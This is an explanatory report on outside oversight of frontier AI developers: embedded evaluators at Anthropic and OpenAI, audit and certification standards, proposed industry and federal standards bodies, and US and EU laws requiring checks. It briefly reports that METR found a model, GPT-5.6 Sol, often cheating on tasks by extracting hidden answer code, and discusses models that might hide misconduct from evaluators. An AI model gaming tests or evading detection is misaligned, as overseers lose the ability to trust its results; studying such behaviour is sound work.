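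According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions. It required extensive redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which ones depended on evidence it couldn't show.

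This is a reasonable compromise if the hidden evidence is clear. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it. Readers can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

METR's terms with Anthropic are still better than those of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because METR at least has the right to tell the public that something is missing. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR (2026) says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

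### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is not well placed to tell outsiders that the run was safe.

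Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

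The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. If Transluce found that an unreleased model routinely deceived its testers, it would tell the committee but could not tell the public, so the arrangement would work only if the committee acted.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

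This rule is reasonable because an engineer may be wrong or imprecise. But employees often know about problems that nobody writes down, such as pressure to approve a release early. If OpenAI won't confirm such a report and Apollo can't find other proof, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

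*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. If an assessor finds a way around the biology filters, this delay protects the public, because early publication would show attackers the method. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that the company broke its own rules, because nobody can exploit that information.

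OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but the programme gives them less. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to what he promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considers this too narrow for a credible embedded assessment.

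Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the pilot because the company let these groups in voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, the pilots are hard to place on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The assessors can see internal models, training records and safety documents, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But AAL-2 also requires a broader look at the company's practices, which an assessor confined to part of one training run can't provide.

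### Can colleagues be a check?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, while a bank can't send its supervisor away. Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff, and argues that it is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

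Embedding could make this worse, because evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may come to see problems as the staff do. They may also hesitate to publish something if they could lose their access over it. METR's defence is that it discloses conflicts it can't remove and doesn't depend on the companies for money. Its candour about Anthropic's redactions is some evidence that it will publish things a company might prefer to leave out. But a report on how fast research is going doesn't threaten a product. Publishing a finding that ought to delay a profitable release would be a better test, and I would want to see METR do that before relying on its independence.

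That sentence of caution applies to the evaluators' authority as well as their character.

METR couldn't stop the release even if it published such a finding. It could only inform others who might stop it, such as Anthropic's board, Anthropic's customers or a government.

### Too few evaluators and too few harms

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast releases and rising computing costs are straining evaluators as models become harder to measure. Companies also tend to use the same few evaluators. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so if it has a blind spot, both companies' assessments may share it.

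Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems is how to expand the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality. They suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in fields such as biosafety, and that an accreditation programme could certify auditors at several levels. Accreditation would help buyers recognise good auditors, but it wouldn't quickly produce more people who understand both virology and how language models are trained.

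With so few evaluators, the choice of harms to examine matters a great deal. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four outside groups assessing OpenAI has the stated task of checking its biology filters, though a customer might assume that one does. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity. None of the announced tasks at OpenAI centres on social harms such as addiction or the encouragement of self-harm, although Brundage and colleagues include these in the scope of a full audit. Specialised assessments are useful as long as their reports make clear which harms nobody examined.

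### What a perfect audit would leave open

If an audit of a new model had none of these problems, the auditors would be numerous, highly skilled and free to publish, the company would hide nothing, and they would have as long as they needed. They could then establish that the biology filters ran on every product, that the company reported its tests honestly, and that no attack they tried had worked.

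Independent assessors can't establish that a system's filters will hold next month. Someone may invent a new jailbreak, or the developer may connect the model to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions change. Continuous monitoring can detect such changes quickly, but not an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

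The auditors might not be able to measure what the model can do. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, and more independence from OpenAI would not have made them any better.

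Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Access to training records and internal computations would help auditors tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misconduct, but there is no settled method for doing this.

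In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims, which would at least force companies to state them. For the biology safeguards, the claim that "they hold" would have to become something like "a novice with $30,000 and three months has less than a 1% chance of getting past them".

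Even then, the auditors could establish only whether the claim is true, not whether 1% is low enough or whether a blocked attacker could get the same help from another company. To judge whether a safeguard is adequate, auditors need a standard that defines "adequate".

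## What kinds of standard exist and what each one proves

A standard is a published set of criteria that lets different people check the same thing in the same way. Auditors who use one don't have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate, and customers can compare reports on different companies. How much a company proves by passing depends on what the criteria cover.

A process standard specifies what a company must do, and a result standard specifies what its product must achieve. For a factory that makes fire doors, a process standard might require trained staff, regular inspections and good records. A result standard might require a door to hold back a fire for 30 minutes. A factory with perfect records can still make doors that burn through in 10 minutes if the design is bad.

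A process standard might require a developer to test its safeguards before release and have a senior manager approve the results. A chatbot that helps with weapons whenever someone pastes in a jailbreak from a public website could pass even if the tests went badly, as long as the manager read the results and accepted the risk. A result standard might require that ten experts each spend 50 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and fail to find one. The same chatbot would probably fail within hours. It should also fail FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, another result standard, though a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

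Meeting a result standard shows only how a model performed on the day of the test, and a new jailbreak may appear a week later. A process standard can cover the staff and monitoring the developer needs to notice the jailbreak and repair its filters.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a process standard for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI, from a bank to a frontier developer. The organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, choose measures to address them, and correct what goes wrong. A certifier normally does a full audit every three years and a smaller check each year in between. Companies use the certificate to reassure customers and regulators. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, names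 KPMG Australia among the businesses it has certified.

The developer of the weak chatbot could get this certificate. The standard requires the company to assess the risk of misuse and decide what to do about it, but sets no limit on how often a jailbreak may succeed. An auditor should object if the company never considered jailbreaks or ignored its own procedures, but has little to object to if the company recorded its reasons for accepting the risk. The company also defines which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer has to check that the product is included.

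The certificate does prove that the company has made someone responsible for the risk and keeps records of its decisions. Without such records, outside auditors would struggle to find out who approved a release and on what evidence.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers themselves. Accreditation bodies use it to judge, at accreditation and at intervals afterwards, whether a certifier's auditors are competent and thorough enough to assess companies under 42001. According to BSI, hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of them also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence. BSI sells certification and so benefits if buyers distrust its unaccredited competitors, but the problem is real. 42006 makes two certifiers more likely to reach the same verdict on the same company, but that verdict is no more informative about the chatbot,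 because auditors still have no pass mark for jailbreaks.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 is closer to a result standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents, wrote it. Companies that sell agents to other businesses can use it to show buyers that their product has been tested. Certification covers the company's practices and includes technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter.

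Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offers AIUC-1 certification together with its SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks a company's security controls and, if the company wishes, its controls over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The more demanding version also checks whether the controls worked over several months. Companies typically renew the report every year, and business customers often ask to see it before sharing their data.

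A company with a clean SOC 2 report could still produce a chatbot with weak safeguards. The SOC 2 examination looks at protection against intruders and careless employees, so it provides useful evidence about how well the company protects a model's parameters from theft, but almost none about whether the model would refuse to help someone planning a poisoning. AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent's behaviour, which is why it makes sense to pair it with SOC 2.

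Whether the chatbot would fail AIUC-1 depends on which attacks the testers try. A business that buys a customer-service agent worries mostly about leaked data and false promises to customers. An agent can do well on tests for those failures even if no expert has spent a week trying to get weapons advice from it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, yet she warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

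Quarterly testing catches broken safeguards much sooner than annual testing. If a safeguard breaks on a random day and only scheduled tests can reveal it, quarterly tests find the problem after about six and a half weeks on average, and annual tests after six months. Six and a half weeks is still a long time for a frontier model. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak three days after the model was released.

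### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a body that would set a pass mark for frontier models. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The new body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before release in the United States.

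The tests would cover hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, as well as deception and attempts by agents to get around their guardrails. Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter. Companies would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune a model to pass. He would also encourage developers to follow good practices such as vetting key staff and publishing technical details of their models. The proposal therefore combines a result standard with a voluntary process standard. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

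Completing the 15,000 hours of expert work needed to show a failure rate below 1% in thirty days would take nearly 90 people working full time, for one model and one field of misuse. The body could automate much of this work, or spread it over the months before release if developers gave it early access. Either way, it would need a lot of money and skilled people, which is why Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding.

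The idea was popular at first. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival companies, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry.

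### From a federal plan to a private one

By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body among themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

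According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account of the same report, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

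The group was also considering candidates for the leading posts, some of whom it had not yet approached. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject well, but each would need to stay out of some decisions, because an authority that accredits auditors may have to rule on METR and its standards would certainly apply to OpenAI.

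There is no sign that the Authority had opened by early December. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing "a starting point" for shared safety standards. The Authority has not yet published a standard for developers to pass or fail.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The reported Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
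| Legal powers | Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, and members must follow its rules | None at first. Later, a model must pass before release in the United States | None reported, and membership rules undecided |
| Government supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | Federal oversight | None planned |
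| Funding | Mainly fees from the firms it oversees | Mostly industry | No details reported |
| Penalties | Can fine, suspend or expel firms and bar individuals | Exclusion from the US market, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |

The original proposal most clearly resembles FINRA in its industry funding, which is the least useful feature to copy alone. A brokerage firm that left FINRA over a ruling it disliked would lose most of its business. A developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its model, unless a law or major customers demanded membership.

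The SEC also protects the public and new firms from rules that mainly suit FINRA's established members. The Authority would have no such overseer. Its founders might also face challenges under competition law, since regulators tend to be suspicious when the largest companies in a market agree on when anyone may release a product.

Even a faithful copy of FINRA would face problems that FINRA doesn't. FINRA's examiners mostly look at what brokers have already done, such as trades, charges and advice to clients, while examiners of a frontier model have to predict what people will manage to do with it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA's examiners have never found anything that had to be kept secret for national security. A body with early access to every frontier model would soon hold many such findings, which foreign spies would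 want.

### Design choices

Nguyen and colleagues wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in July, when the White House was still considering a federal version. They think a body like FINRA could work, and that its success depends on details nobody had yet decided. They worry most about financial conflicts of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the public lost trust in the ratings. FINRA tries to address this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

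The article therefore proposes to split the work three ways. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Organisations with a record of public service would run the tests, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Outside funding for specifications seems to me the most valuable of these suggestions, because a small change in the pass mark can decide whether a company may release a product worth billions. Writing specifications also costs far less than testing models, so a foundation or a government could afford it.

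Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one if it disliked a finding. They would settle in advance which findings the body publishes, which it shares only with the developer and which it classifies, since officials tend to classify more when no rule exists. They propose scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to keep good evaluators. Allied governments and public-interest groups would get seats, partly because officials in Brussels or Tokyo are unlikely to accept the conclusions of a body that American companies fund.

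One of their recommendations conflicts with the case for result standards. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score at one moment, because models change so quickly. A score does become outdated, but the developer of the weak chatbot could still earn a certificate for processes alone. The body could avoid this by measuring what the processes achieve. For example, it could require a company to block any public universal jailbreak within three days, and check the company's logs for compliance.

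### For and against self-regulation

The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies have the expertise, computers and money, and can start without waiting for Congress. They can also change a test in weeks, while a government agency may need months or years to change a rule. Distrust of political control is another reason. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing, which a regulator under White House control would not provide. This argument supports the Standards Authority only if the Authority is also independent of the three companies founding it. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is positive about the voluntary commitment that the White House and several companies released in the autumn. He sees it as a path towards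 self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

Competitors fear that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere came last in SaferAI's comparison of safety policies, so it has its own reasons to dislike strict standards, but the worry may still be justified. Hassabis would exempt models well behind the frontier, which protects most small companies, but a company that is just catching up would face tests that its established rivals had helped write.

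Coverage is a more serious weakness. According to 李, the working group didn't expect Meta and many open-source developers to take part in the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover their models if those models became capable enough. A voluntary body attracts companies that already take some care. Because attackers can switch models, even a strict standard may prevent little harm until careless developers have to meet it too.

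Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier set up the Frontier Model Forum with similar aims. Someone who had worked with the Forum offered a more cynical view in the same report, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public worry. The Authority could answer this criticism by publishing a test that one of its founders fails.

Congress may legislate before the plan is carried out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress had three bills before it that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two of the bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models. Those organisations would need criteria, and they might well start from a private standard if one already existed.

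### Precise standards and lasting ones

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared international risk management standards with frontier developers' safety policies. It found that the standards were more systematic, but they were often abstract, weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and were updated too slowly for it. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, so ISO 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028. Several generations of models will have been replaced by then.

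A standard stays current longer if its wording is abstract, but abstract requirements are also easier to claim to meet. Even the maker of a chatbot with weak safeguards can claim to comply with "The developer shall maintain appropriate safeguards." A specific requirement such as "The model shall resist these 1,500 jailbreaks" is easy to check, but developers can train their filters on the list while attackers move on to other methods. After a year or so, a pass might prove only that the developer had prepared for the listed jailbreaks.

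A standard can avoid much of this trade-off by specifying the outcome precisely and leaving out the method. IEC 61508, the standard for automatic shutdown systems, has lasted since the 1990s partly because it limits how often a system may fail without prescribing a particular valve. An AI standard could similarly require that a novice with $30,000 and three months have less than a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. That requirement would still apply as new jailbreaks appeared. The test methods would have to change, but they could sit in a separate document that experts revise every few months.

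Work on this second layer has begun. An initiative called Appia plans to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the UK institute's similar plans for technical best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not intend to make any of this compulsory.

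Whoever revises the test methods controls how strict the standard is in practice. An industry body that revised them quarterly would have four chances a year to make the tests easier without changing the headline requirement. It could guard against this by running the old and new tests on the same few models and publishing both sets of scores. If models that failed the old tests passed the new ones with the same safeguards, outsiders would know that the tests had become easier.

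## Pledges and laws that require outside checks

Developers can ignore even an excellent standard unless a pledge or law requires them to accept outside checks. Several pledges and laws now do, ranging from a pledge that six companies signed at the White House to European rules with large fines, and Congress is considering more. The table compares five of these measures, the last of which is only a draft.

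| Measure | Who must act | What someone checks | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's own safety controls work | A committee of the company's board | No penalty |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Advanced models, before release | The federal government | No penalty |
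| California's SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | No outside check required | The public, and the state for incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Each large-scale risk from a model, usually with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office | Under the law behind the code, up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
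| House draft bill, June 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Whether the company follows its rules and whether its safeguards are adequate | A federal centre, and states that ask | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". No foreign developer signed the accord, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

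*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and keep those models from breaking into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them.

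The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies will find it hard to police each other if each auditor reports only to the board of the company it audits, because rivals would then hear of a failure only if the company disclosed it. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may help them see more of what the others are doing.

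The accord leaves room for later laws, and its supporters disagree about whether any should follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is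 no deadline for an auditor to finish.

A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has decided what the auditor should check. The standards are also internal, so they can differ between companies. Suppose one company requires 300 independent expert attacks on its filters, another requires 30, and no attack succeeds. The first result supports a failure rate below 1% and the second only a rate below about 10%, yet both companies could announce that an auditor found their controls working.

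Desai calls the lack of rules for auditors a "giant loophole". The accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties before they start and submit to independent quality review. The gap is real, but Desai heads an assurance firm and would probably gain from such rules, since they could exclude cheaper competitors. Another commercial auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and openly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from "being undercut".

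It is also unclear whether METR's work at Anthropic and the four outside assessments at OpenAI count, since none has yet covered all of a company's controls.

### Early access for the government

Trump had already introduced another voluntary check through an executive order signed on 2 June 2026. It encourages developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. An earlier outline asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House abandoned that version after companies complained.

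The National Security Agency uses a classified set of benchmarks to decide which models the order covers. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents customers from knowing whether a model they use was advanced enough to be covered. According to the blogger Goryachev, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had agreed on a voluntary testing framework with the White House by early August.

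The order doesn't penalise developers that refuse to take part, and it forbids agencies to require a licence or advance approval for AI products. The government can still act under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5.

### California's law and its first year

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report on each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks, though they can lawfully report that none were. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

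The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about its risks, but it has much less power over a company that writes a weak framework and follows it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasons for this restraint. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The government then checks what they report.

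The study treats the law as a first step. It concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. So far, the state has relied on developers' claims more than it has checked them. Since the study was finished, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Office of Emergency Services, so the contributors know the subject from several sides, but not all of them are disinterested now.

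### Three states prepare for audits

Illinois has gone further than California. Its Senate Bill 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes this law and preparations in Virginia and California. The coalition is not a neutral observer, because it campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

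Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. California passed two further laws in 2026. In one, the state asks an agency to gather working groups that will write standards for auditors. The other creates a public register and forbids anyone not on it from selling AI audits.

Illinois requires companies to buy an audit but relies on "a profession that does not exist", according to the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026). California is organising that profession but does not require frontier developers to hire auditors. Illinois could adopt California's standards if they turn out well. Until then, auditors in Illinois have to decide for themselves what a competent audit looks like.

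The coalition hopes that AI auditors will behave like accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the company accounts they sign. Arthur Andersen collapsed after it had approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if people discover its mistakes. A company that hides its debts usually runs out of money eventually, while a company with weak biology filters may go for years without anyone exploiting them. An auditor who approved those filters after a superficial check could keep an excellent reputation.

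### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and companies can comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model could do so if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

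A developer that signs the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each large-scale risk, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it advertises for evaluators and finds no suitable ones. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few qualified evaluators are available, so developers may well need the second exemption, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

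The developer reports the results to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and has to publish at most a summary. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

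Meta still has to obey the Act, which requires adversarial testing of such models but allows the developer to do it internally. Refusing the code may therefore spare Meta an outside evaluation, but Meta has to persuade the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

For the first year, developers had duties under these rules but faced no fines. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

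### A draft law with compulsory audits

The most detailed plan for compulsory audits across the United States is the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require every large frontier developer to hire a licensed auditor within a year and have audits every six months. The Commerce Department's CAISI would license the auditors after checking their methods and their independence from the industry.

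Auditors would have much stronger rights than the groups now working at OpenAI, who depend on the company's consent. A developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, and the auditor would have to report any important limit on access. If an auditor learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had gained a new ability, it would have a week to tell CAISI. The developer would have another week to submit a response, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate.

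The public would see much less. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and CAISI would publish only summaries of findings across companies. State attorneys general could request the reports and could sue.

The draft asks auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which a pure process standard avoids. But it defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition could pass a model expected to save 1,000 lives a year and cause 900 deaths, even though better safeguards might prevent most of those deaths at little cost. Two honest auditors could also reach opposite conclusions because one was more optimistic about medical research. A limit on expected harm would be easier to audit.

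The penalties also don't cover a developer that leaves safeguards in place after the auditor has found them inadequate. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, not filing a response to the audit, failing to keep records or misleading CAISI. It could also be penalised for breaking its own published framework. CAISI's regulations could make some repairs compulsory, but the draft gives CAISI no clear power to block a model. Under the draft, CAISI's director would report to Congress on gaps in the centre's authority, and the lack of this power would be an obvious gap to report first.

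The developer would choose and hire its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, but CAISI could revoke the auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be badly protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky new business, but it removes much of the financial threat that keeps other professionals careful.

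### Federal law and the states

For three years, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use finished products. The audit system would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have a year to hire their first auditor, so audits would be compulsory for only about two years. If courts decided that the ban covered Illinois's audit requirement, the country might have no compulsory audits during the first year.

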